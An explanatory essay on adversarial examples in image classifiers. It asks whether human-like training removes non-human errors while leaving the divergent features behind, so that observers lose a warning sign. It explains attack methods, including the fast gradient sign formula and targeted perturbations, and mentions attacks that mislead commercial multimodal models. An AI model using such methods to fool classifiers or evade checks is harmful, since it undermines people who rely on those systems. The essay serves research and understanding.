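# Non-human errors as a warning sign, and whether training networks to be human-like removes it

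## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Neural networks that recognise objects in photographs sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that an image-recognition network called GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda". They then shifted each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, choosing whether to raise or lower each one. The altered picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". The network's confidence score also rose, from 57.7% for the panda to 99.3% for the gibbon, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures.

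Most researchers who work on non-human errors want to eliminate them, but some writers also find them useful because they can reveal how a network differs from people. When a network labels a panda as a gibbon after a change to the picture that nobody can see, it seems to be using something in the picture that people do not use. If engineers then train the network to behave more like a person and the mistakes stop, that difference may be gone, or it may remain mostly intact with no outward sign. The argument that it often remains, and that people then know less about the network than they did before, has four premises. Understanding them requires some knowledge of how these networks work.

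### How a classifier gets from pixels to an answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, given as numerical pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the classifier as a function $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \{1, \dots, k\}$, where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $k$ the number of labels.

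The network turns the picture into a label through layers of arithmetic. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the early work, the first layer passes small grids of weights (filters) across the picture, and each filter gives a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, and so on. Early layers detect edges, corners and colour, and later ones detect more complex patterns, as *Using Different Types of Artificial Neural Networks to Classify 2D Matrix Codes* describes. The last layer gives each label a score, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. The "confidence" in the panda example is that label's score after all the scores are rescaled to add up to one.

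The network learns its filters during training, without an engineer writing them. The weights start out random. The network labels a picture, a formula called the loss measures how far the output was from the correct label, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss. After enough labelled pictures the classifier is usually right, but nothing in the procedure pushes it to be right for the reasons a person would be.

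Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this exact for the simple case of two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature, in their definition, is any function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and call it $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

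$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

In other words, the feature is, on average, positive when the label is $+1$ and negative when it is $-1$. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the sign of the total as its answer. Standard training favours features only for their usefulness, so it gives no special preference to ears and tails. If a faint texture that people cannot make out predicts the label equally well, the classifier will tend to use that too. Most functions of a picture are not useful, and the argument concerns only the features that a network or a person actually uses to reach an answer.

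A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given picture, and the pattern they form is the network's representation of the picture. Two systems can give the same answers from different representations, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that even within a single network, ordinary training tends to leave several separate mechanisms for one concept, each active in different contexts, when one would have been enough.

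An invariance is a change that a system ignores. A classifier needs many of them, since a panda is still a panda when it moves to the left of the frame or the light fades. Designers build in some invariances, for instance through pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by summarising neighbouring values. According to *Application of Deep Learning in Neuroradiology*, pooling helps a network tolerate moderate distortions. The network learns other invariances during training, and these may differ from people's.

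Besides responding to changes that people ignore, as GoogLeNet did, a network can ignore changes that people find enormous. Researchers look for such cases with model metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural picture does. To a person, a metamer may look like noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes an earlier finding that the metamers people fail to recognise are largely the ones that other networks also fail to recognise. This suggests that each network has some invariances of its own, which the task never required.

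### The first adversarial-example papers

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples. They were testing an assumption many methods relied on, that a network that labels a picture correctly will also correctly label any picture that differs from it only slightly. For a picture $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x + r) = l$, while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. Finding the minimum is hard, so they used an optimisation routine that approximates it. It succeeded on every network and picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, labels all the altered pictures "ostrich", and the alterations are so slight that the paper prints them magnified ten times.

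Their test on handwritten digits is more telling, I think, than the ostriches.

They added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. The alterations found by their search were roughly a sixteenth as large but reduced accuracy to zero. A person would do badly on the noisy digits and well on the others. Some pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others, even networks trained on different data. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of the six digit classifiers they compared, but any such transfer is hard to explain by the quirks of a single training run.

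A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is the loss for picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. One of the researchers' digit networks mislabelled 89.4% of the pictures altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers attribute the weakness to networks behaving too much like simple weighted sums, which is one explanation among several.

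Because the calculation took little computation, they could produce new adversarial examples throughout training and train the network on the correct labels for them. This method, called adversarial training, cut the error rate on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the retrained network still got one wrong, its confidence averaged 81.4%.

In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version of the idea that these errors reveal something about what classifiers have learned. They suggested that classifiers with excellent test scores have not learned the concepts that determine the right label, and have instead built a "Potemkin village" that works on ordinary pictures but fails on improbable ones. These errors still occur. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used basic, long-known techniques to mislead commercial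 systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they call the problem "still largely unsolved".

### The four premises

A non-human error, which much of the literature calls "alien", is one that people would not make on the same input under comparable conditions. A divergence is a difference between the features or representations a network uses and those people use, whether or not it shows in behaviour. Human-like training is any training that rewards a network for matching human judgments, human errors or brain recordings, or for relying on the same cues as people. Adversarial training counts to the extent that it pushes a network to ignore changes that people ignore.

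The argument then runs:

1. Non-human errors are evidence of divergence.
2. Human-like training makes non-human errors rarer.
3. Human-like training reduces the divergence less than it reduces the errors.
4. People judging the system rely on non-human errors to learn about the divergence, and have no equally good substitute.

Therefore, after human-like training, people know less about a difference that is still there.

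The conclusion is about what people know, so it could hold even if the retrained network is more accurate, safer and more pleasant to use than the old one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If training reduced the divergence as fast as it reduced the errors, a network that had stopped making non-human errors would also have stopped being very different from people, and observers could reasonably stop worrying. Suppose instead that training removes nine in ten of the errors but only a third of the divergence (these figures are invented). An observer who judges by the errors will then think the network is much closer to human than it is. Errors are measured as a rate, while divergence is measured as a distance between patterns of activity or a similar score, so the claim that training reduces divergence less than errors is unclear until someone specifies how to compare the two.

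Premise 4 could be false even if the other three are true. Perhaps few observers drew the right lesson from non-human errors, so observers would lose little if the errors disappeared. Or they may have better evidence, such as tests with metamers, which can reveal a divergence from humans in a network whose everyday answers look human.

The argument is about the features a network uses, not its goals. A network can recognize pandas by strange features without having strange aims, or any aims at all. For this reason, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* uses image classification only as an analogy when it discusses motivations.

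### Who has defended what

The four premises do not seem to have a single proponent. Writers have mostly defended them separately, sometimes for opposite purposes.

Premise 1 is the most widely shared. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that if networks had learned all the human concepts and no others, adversarial attacks would be impossible. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report a similar view among researchers, but their experiment complicates it. They showed 200 people 48 odd patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Each pattern came with the network's label and a random one, and people guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So people can detect at least some of what the network's answers depend on, though these patterns were very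 different from the invisible changes to the panda.

People who want networks to make human-like errors usually see such errors simply as progress. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) propose engineering language models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising a model more heavily for less intelligible ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also wants systems to make only human-like or animal-like mistakes. It gives the example of a classifier that calls a cow a camel because the cow is standing on sand, and compares fixing such errors one at a time to whack-a-mole. Removing non-human errors would do no harm if training changed the features themselves, but a penalty on unintelligible mistakes acts directly only on the mistakes. Training that makes networks resist small alterations also lowers their ordinary accuracy. The most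 robust image classifiers in *VanillaBench* (2026) score 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median standard model on this measure.

Support for premise 3 comes largely from experiments that compare networks with people. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues, in which people tried to recognise metamers from over a dozen image networks. Metamers from the deeper layers resembled noise, and people did little better than chance. Adversarial training helped more than the other methods tried, but still left a gap. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports simulations in which networks generated human-like judgments, and checks whether the network that best fitted a set of judgments was the one that had produced it. Even with millions of judgments, the method tested picked the right network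 less than 80% of the time. A network can therefore match human behaviour closely while having the wrong representation. This makes premise 3 possible, but does not show that it is true of any particular kind of training.

The evidence for premise 4 is mostly opinion and anecdote. In 2011 IBM's Watson, on its way to winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities. Pinhanez (2021), in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*, considers such obvious blunders good because they made the public distrust a system that deserved distrust. A worker in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) says errors are harder to detect when a system "just answers like a person". People seem to judge one another similarly. Schneier and Sanders note that random, incomprehensible mistakes are rare in humans and often point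 to a more serious problem. None of these sources measures how much anyone learns about a network's features from its strange errors.

Two online essays come closest to the whole argument. *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models*, a forum post about GPT-4-era chatbots, observes that a model's dumb mistakes help people realise how brittle it is. It warns that once glaring mistakes become rare, users may forget this and rely on the model too much. In the discussion under the post, its author distinguishes "feeling alien" from "being alien", which is nearly the distinction between non-human errors and divergence. But the post does not attribute the rarity of such mistakes to human-like training.

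In *Reasons not to trust AI*, David Krueger takes adversarial inputs as evidence that AIs have "alien concepts". He adds that training AIs to act human makes their apparent trustworthiness a less reliable sign, but he doesn't claim that the training removes the adversarial errors. One commenter suggested that the errors may have little to do with concepts and may come instead from differences in how networks and people process raw sensory input, which might be fixable. Krueger called this a good point and said he knew of no research that had framed the question that way.

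## When an error counts as non-human

Suppose a network gives picture $x$ the wrong label $w$. Let $h_C(w \mid x)$ be the share of people who would also answer $w$ under conditions $C$. This share can change with how long people look, how well the screen lets them see the picture and which answers they may give, so $C$ specifies all three. The error is non-human if the share is close to zero, no higher than careless button-presses would produce, when $C$ gives people about as good an opportunity to identify the picture as the network had.

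By this definition, how often an error occurs doesn't determine whether it is non-human. A classifier that mistakes one husky in a thousand for a wolf is making a rare error, but people make it too. Calling every upside-down chair a bicycle is a non-human error despite being frequent, because no person would do it. Errors on hard inputs usually don't count as non-human, because people also fail when fog or noise hides the object.

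Hurry is harder to rule out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect with 960 two-choice questions about pictures. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. Some read the question only afterwards, and some also read it beforehand. Average accuracy was 66.9% for people who only glimpsed the picture and 81.0% for people who knew the question and took their time. On one of the ten sets of questions, the gap was 24 points. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 scored higher than the people who only glimpsed the picture, but only 6 scored higher than those who knew the question and took their time.

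The claim that people don't make a particular error means little without a stated viewing time, and researchers seldom give one. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduce tests of this kind. Of these, 52 included no human score, and only one gave a time limit for its human participants.

### Error consistency

Applying the definition to a single error takes many people looking at a single picture. Most researchers instead compare whole patterns of errors, and the standard measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa. For each picture they record only whether an observer, human or machine, was right or wrong. Two observers $i$ and $j$ with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ will agree on many pictures by luck, both being right or both wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the expected share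 of agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j).$$

Error consistency compares this with the share of agreement they actually show, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

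Here is an invented example. A person and two networks each label 100 pictures, and all three get 80 right.

| | Person and network A | Person and network B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 4 |
| Only one of them right | 10 | 32 |
| $c_{\text{obs}}$ | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| $c_{\text{exp}}$ | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.69 | 0 |

The networks are equally accurate. But most of network A's errors are on pictures the person also gets wrong, while network B shares only four errors with the person, the number expected by chance.

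The measure has two weaknesses here. It ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so a person who calls a cat a "dog" and a network that calls it an "oven" count as agreeing. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that it also depends on how well the two accuracies match. Suppose a third network got 95 of the 100 pictures right, and the person had also missed the other five. Its $\kappa$ with that person would be only about 0.35, although it got every picture right that the person did.

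### The noise ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so we shouldn't expect a network to reach a $\kappa$ of 1. The noise ceiling is the best agreement we could expect, given how much people agree among themselves. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, calculated it for ten people who had named objects from their black silhouettes. The average $\kappa$ over all 45 pairs was 0.489, and single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

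A network is usually scored against the whole group, and a group average could be easier to match than one erratic individual. Athreya and Malladi checked this by comparing each person with the average of the other nine, and the result was almost the same, at 0.487. Individuals ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so a network can score somewhat above the ceiling and still fall within the human range.

### How far networks fall short

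Early networks agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another. Geirhos and colleagues tested both on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Pairs of people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reached 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, from 2012, did slightly better at 0.080. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. On line drawings, two networks with quite different designs reached 0.793 with each other.

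Newer models score higher. On a larger set of distorted pictures, Wolff and colleagues measured 0.28 for a large network trained on captioned pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 on a newer set of distortions. Small differences in these scores mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated an earlier ranking with confidence intervals. It found that people clearly agreed more with each other than with the models, but the models' intervals overlapped too much to say which model was most human-like.

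The amount of distortion in the pictures also matters. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) graded 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how far they lowered human accuracy, so that a blur and a loss of contrast could count as equally hard. Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. The networks shared fewer of these failures. But when a person and a network were both wrong, several networks gave the person's wrong label nearly as often as another person would.

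As distortion increased, people's errors varied more from person to person, and the error consistency of convolutional networks with people fell almost to zero for blur and random noise. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, a newer design, under mild distortion but less human-like under heavy distortion. Under the heaviest distortion, people were guessing and hardly agreed with each other, and Xu and colleagues left those pictures out of the comparison. An error on those pictures can't count as non-human, because people have no common answer for it to differ from.

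None of the models that Xu and colleagues tested came near the human ceiling. Athreya and Malladi, who included much more recent commercial models, found a few that did. Of their 45 models, 34 named the silhouettes more accurately than people did, and four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also matched human error consistency. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the ceiling. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower error consistency. These results come from one task with 80 pictures, and the models ranked differently on different tasks, so a match on silhouettes is weak evidence of a match on other tasks.

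The shortfall of those 30 models also mixes non-human errors with correct answers, because a network loses agreement with people both when it fails where they succeed and when it succeeds where they fail. Kang and colleagues separate the two. Each of their models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, most of these questions came from three sets with a lot of fine detail, which people may have been unable to make out on a screen of fixed size. Individual models also missed as many as 353 questions that most people got right, but the strong models seldom missed the same ones. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by at least nine of the eleven strongest models.

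The same study suggests that some machine errors resemble those people make when rushed. Models that process the picture and the question separately tended to fail on the same questions as people who had only glimpsed the picture, but the overlap was about what the models' accuracy alone would predict. Models that process the two together, especially the more accurate ones, made errors more like those of people who took their time. Kang and colleagues draw no conclusion from this about whether models and people share mechanisms.

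### Can people guess the machine's wrong answer?

These comparisons use pictures that nobody designed to trick a particular network, but the more notorious errors come from pictures designed to do so. Zhou and Firestone found that people usually prefer the network's label for an odd pattern to a random one, which suggests that even some of these errors are less strange than they look. A network can only choose from its list of labels, so it can't answer "coloured stripes", and people restricted in the same way may make the same choice.

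Zhou and Firestone made the task harder in later experiments. They offered people all 48 labels at once, and 88% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance. When they asked people "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the machine's answer, the figure was 90%. People also did better than chance on patterns that look like television static.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to this way of counting. With 48 labels, someone guessing would match the network on about one picture in 48, so matching it on two is enough to count as agreeing. They calculated that 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if blindfolded. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Much of the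 agreement came from a few pictures, such as one that the network labelled "chainlink fence" and that does look like a chainlink fence.

In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues also showed people a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", and offered the options volcano, missile, table lamp and lighter, all of which fit an orange curve. Over ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Another group, given random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels, including the three alternatives that people found just as good. The researchers also produced patterns on which people did no better than chance, whatever the options.

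Zhou and Firestone answer the point about confidence by noting that a network's confidence comes from a formula that exaggerates the lead of the top label, and that the same formula applied to people's votes could also give a very high number. That would work for most of the static patterns, where the network's label was usually people's most popular choice. It fails for about three quarters of the 48 original patterns, where people's most popular choice was a different label. People can often tell what kind of thing the network's label refers to, but they usually can't tell why the network produced that label rather than a similar one.

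### Alterations that change what people see

A more direct test is whether altered pictures also mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed alterations to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network a filter that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, most strongly away from the centre. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and each person pressed a button to choose between two categories, such as cat or dog.

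People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. That could have happened just because the alterations made the pictures harder to see, so the experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but stops it lining up with the picture. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures than on those with the alteration the right way up. In the other, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the category the alteration aimed at more often than chance, so the alteration influenced their answers as well as making the picture harder to see.

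This result doesn't mean the panda error counts as human. These alterations were large enough to notice on a screen, and the true object was usually obvious when people looked for longer. By the definition above, most of these errors count as human only if people in the comparison see the image for just a fraction of a second.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much stronger effect. They compared picture alterations designed with a standard network to ones designed with robust networks, whose answers mostly stay the same under small changes because of adversarial training. They limited each alteration to a straight-line distance of 30 between the original pixel values and the new ones, while two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among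 nine kinds of animal.

Alterations from the standard network hardly affected people's answers. With alterations of the same size from a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of that animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain this result, though it may explain the one Elsayed and colleagues found.

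If 90% of people no longer see a dog in an altered picture, a network that no longer answers "dog" may be describing the picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered picture, but they admit that it is hard to say what a picture "really" shows once somebody has changed it. This matters less for deciding whether an error is non-human, because an answer that most people share with the network isn't non-human, whether or not it is wrong.

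### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, groups many of these cases under the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they know that things fall and just have poor control of their hands. Similarly, a network may give an odd answer because its output is limited or because it and people could see different things, so the answer doesn't necessarily show that the network lacks an ability people have.

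To find out, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Elsayed and colleagues did the first with a blurring filter, and Zhou and Firestone did the second by restricting people to a fixed list of labels. The third has been tried with small patches of photographs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch but fail abruptly when the patch shrinks a little further, while networks given the same patches got worse gradually. When another team chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy dropped just as abruptly, which suggests the difference was not as basic as it had looked.

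Wolff and colleagues show how much viewing conditions can affect everyday errors. The people in their comparison saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, a viewing time at which human vision loses much of the fine detail, while the network received every pixel. Blurring the network's input, without retraining it, raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, closing about half of the gap between models and people. The researchers chose the blur that worked best on these same pictures, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. But that blur was also close to what measurements of human vision would predict for that viewing time.

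Some differences remain after this kind of correction. Firestone's example is telling whether two simple shapes are the same or different. Nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance on such problems. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Blurry human vision can't explain this difference, since people did better, and neither can the list of answers, since there were only two.

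Even so, the failure may be specific to those networks. Kim and colleagues, who ran the test, attributed it to the networks passing information only from earlier layers to later ones. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) argues that visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback. Firestone already knew of an inefficient brute-force solution. The number of examples the networks needed is stronger evidence of a difference than the failure itself.

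### Which errors remain non-human

Whether an error counts as non-human depends partly on whether the human eye is treated as a condition of the test. Firestone treats it as one, because the optics of the eye have little to do with whether minds and machines share an ability. In an argument about features, though, the eye is part of the person. A network that recognises pandas by detail too fine for any human eye uses different features from people, even if it would behave more like them with a blurred picture. Screens, time limits and lists of answers are conditions of the test, since an experimenter can change them without changing the person. Some alterations, as Firestone notes, are too small for an ordinary display to show, in which case people haven't seen the same picture as the network.

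The clearest remaining non-human errors are those that small alterations cause in standard networks. Gaziv and colleagues had people and networks choose from the same nine answers. When the alterations were designed using a standard network, people still named the original animal, even at sizes that misled almost everyone when a robust network was used instead. Neither the display nor the list of answers can explain why people weren't misled by the standard network's alterations.

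Confident labels for meaningless patterns are still non-human, but more for the confidence than for the choice of label. Choosing "volcano" from a fixed list for an orange curve isn't very strange, and some people do it too, but it is strange to be almost certain of it when "table lamp" is also on the list. Patterns on which people do no better than chance are stronger examples of non-human error, because people can't find even a loose resemblance to the label.

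Nobody has a good count of how many of the mistakes networks make on ordinary pictures are non-human. Error consistency shows that most networks and people fail on partly different pictures, but the measure also counts pictures that people get wrong and the network gets right, and it ignores which wrong label was given. A good count would need many people to label each picture a network gets wrong, with enough time and a clear view.

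A robust network's error doesn't count as non-human if the alteration that caused it also changes what most people see. But Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed an alteration about twice as large as the network did to be misled equally often. Some alterations below that size mislead the network without changing most people's answers, and those errors are still non-human.

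## What a non-human error shows about a network's features

When a search finds a tiny change to an image that switches a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", it shows that the network is sensitive to that change. It doesn't yet show that the network relies on anything similar to label ordinary pandas correctly. Something can disrupt a system without being part of how the system normally works, as when a slammed door makes a radio cut out.

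Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, distinguish two possible explanations for a non-human error. The network may have given weight to a quirk that doesn't help on real photographs, in which case better training might remove both the quirk and the errors. Or the change to the image that causes the error may flip something the network uses to get its right answers. Either way, the network responds to something people ignore, so Premise 1, that non-human errors are evidence of divergence, is true in a weak sense. The argument is much more interesting if the error also reveals part of how the network normally works.

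### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature, meaning one that helps predict the label, robust if it stays useful after somebody changes the picture in the most damaging way allowed. Writing $\Delta(x)$ for the set of allowed changes to picture $x$, a robust feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. The "inf" selects the allowed change that does the most harm. A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test even for $\gamma = 0$, which means that the worst allowed changes make it point, on average, to the wrong label. People enter the definition only through $\Delta$, which researchers usually choose so that people barely notice the changes.

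A feature can be both very reliable and very fragile. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two bell-shaped clouds of data, one for each label, where the most accurate classifier weights each independent measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one measurement averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a variance of 1, and a second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. The second is more reliable on unaltered data because it varies so little. The weights are 1 and 40, so an average dog scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 brings the score to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier labels the dog a cat. Lowering the first by 0.2 instead would only bring the score to 4.8.

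### Rebuilding the training pictures

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a network that had already gone through adversarial training. For each training picture $x$, say a dog, they took another training picture at random, say a truck. They then adjusted the truck's pixels to solve

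$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2,$$

where $g$ gives the activations in the layer just before the final scores. The result, $x_r$, produced nearly the same activations as the dog, and they labelled it "dog". Since they had picked the truck at random, anything left over from it was no help in predicting the label. In principle, only the features used by the robust network still were.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures without adversarial training. For comparison, they rebuilt the pictures using a standard network. The table gives each network's accuracy on the original test pictures and on the same pictures altered by a straight-line distance of up to 0.25 or 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

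| Training | Unaltered | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures was enough for ordinary training to produce a fairly robust network. So part of the vulnerability comes from what the pictures contain, not just from the network's design or the training procedure.

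The removal was incomplete, though. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the networks on pictures with each pixel value altered by up to 8/255. The adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while the network trained on the rebuilt pictures kept 2.0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that the network trained on the rebuilt pictures had picked up non-robust features again. When they used it to rebuild the pictures a second time, the results looked much more like a standard network's than a robust one's.

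### Training on labels that look wrong

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives much stronger support to premise 1. For each training picture, they chose a wrong label and found a small alteration that made a standard network give that label. They stored the altered picture with the wrong label as its correct label. In one version they picked the wrong label at random, and in another they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so that all the birds were labelled "cat" and all the deer were labelled "dog".

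A person who learned animals from the shifted set would call birds "cats". But when the researchers trained a new network on that set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, it was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A network trained on the version with random labels was right 63.3% of the time. On a set of larger photographs in nine classes, accuracy was 64.4% after training on shifted labels and 87.9% after training on random labels, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

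The new network had never seen a recognisable cat labelled "cat". It had seen birds with faint alterations, and what it learned from those alterations helped it recognise real cats. So the alterations must contain something that people don't see, but that real cats also have and that predicts the label. The experiment is better evidence of different features than the rebuilt pictures, which show that changing the data can make a network less fragile, because it shows that the alterations that cause errors can also help a network get right answers.

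The shifted labels are a stricter test than the random ones. With random labels, the visible content of a picture starts out unrelated to its label, so a small push towards "cat" could add a trace of ordinary, visible cat features that a network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the randomly labelled set, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. It reached 6.8% from the shifted set, which is below chance, because the visible content there consistently points to the wrong answer and a faint trace can't outweigh it.

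Ilyas and colleagues also made a shifted set using a robust network, whose alterations should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on this set labelled 5.8% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label, as a person would have learned to do. When the alterations came from a standard network instead, the trained network gave only 16.2% the shifted label, so it had relied more on the faint features than on the visible ones.

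Networks don't always learn more from faint features than from those people can see. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the shifted-label experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel value. The new network scored 23.7% on ordinary labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, so it had learned more from what people can see. With a limit on straight-line distance, the network again learned more from the faint features, but it scored only 33.2% on ordinary labels against 27.3% on shifted ones. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% on ordinary labels. All these results are well above chance, but they vary too much to support a general claim that networks learn more from features people can't see.

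Another objection, which Eric Wallace raised in the 2019 discussion, is that the new network may just be copying the old one, whose answers supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept a version of this. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", a second network trained on its labels will also associate green with frogs and get some real frogs right. But the copy does well on real photographs only if the copied features work on them, which is what Engstrom and colleagues set out to show. Networks with designs different from the original's also learned from the relabelled pictures.

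The definition of a non-robust feature includes cases that can't explain the experiment's result. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that adding a useless, fragile feature to an ordinary robust one gives a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. If networks had only such combinations, the alterations would flip just the useless part. A network trained on the shifted set would then connect the robust part with the wrong label and fail on real pictures, but the network in the experiment didn't fail.

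*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding from small photographs of animals and vehicles to medical images. These accuracies don't measure how much a normally trained network relies on features people can't see. A network that reaches 43.7% accuracy with those features alone may give them more or less weight when visible features are also available and correct.

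### Errors that are only bugs

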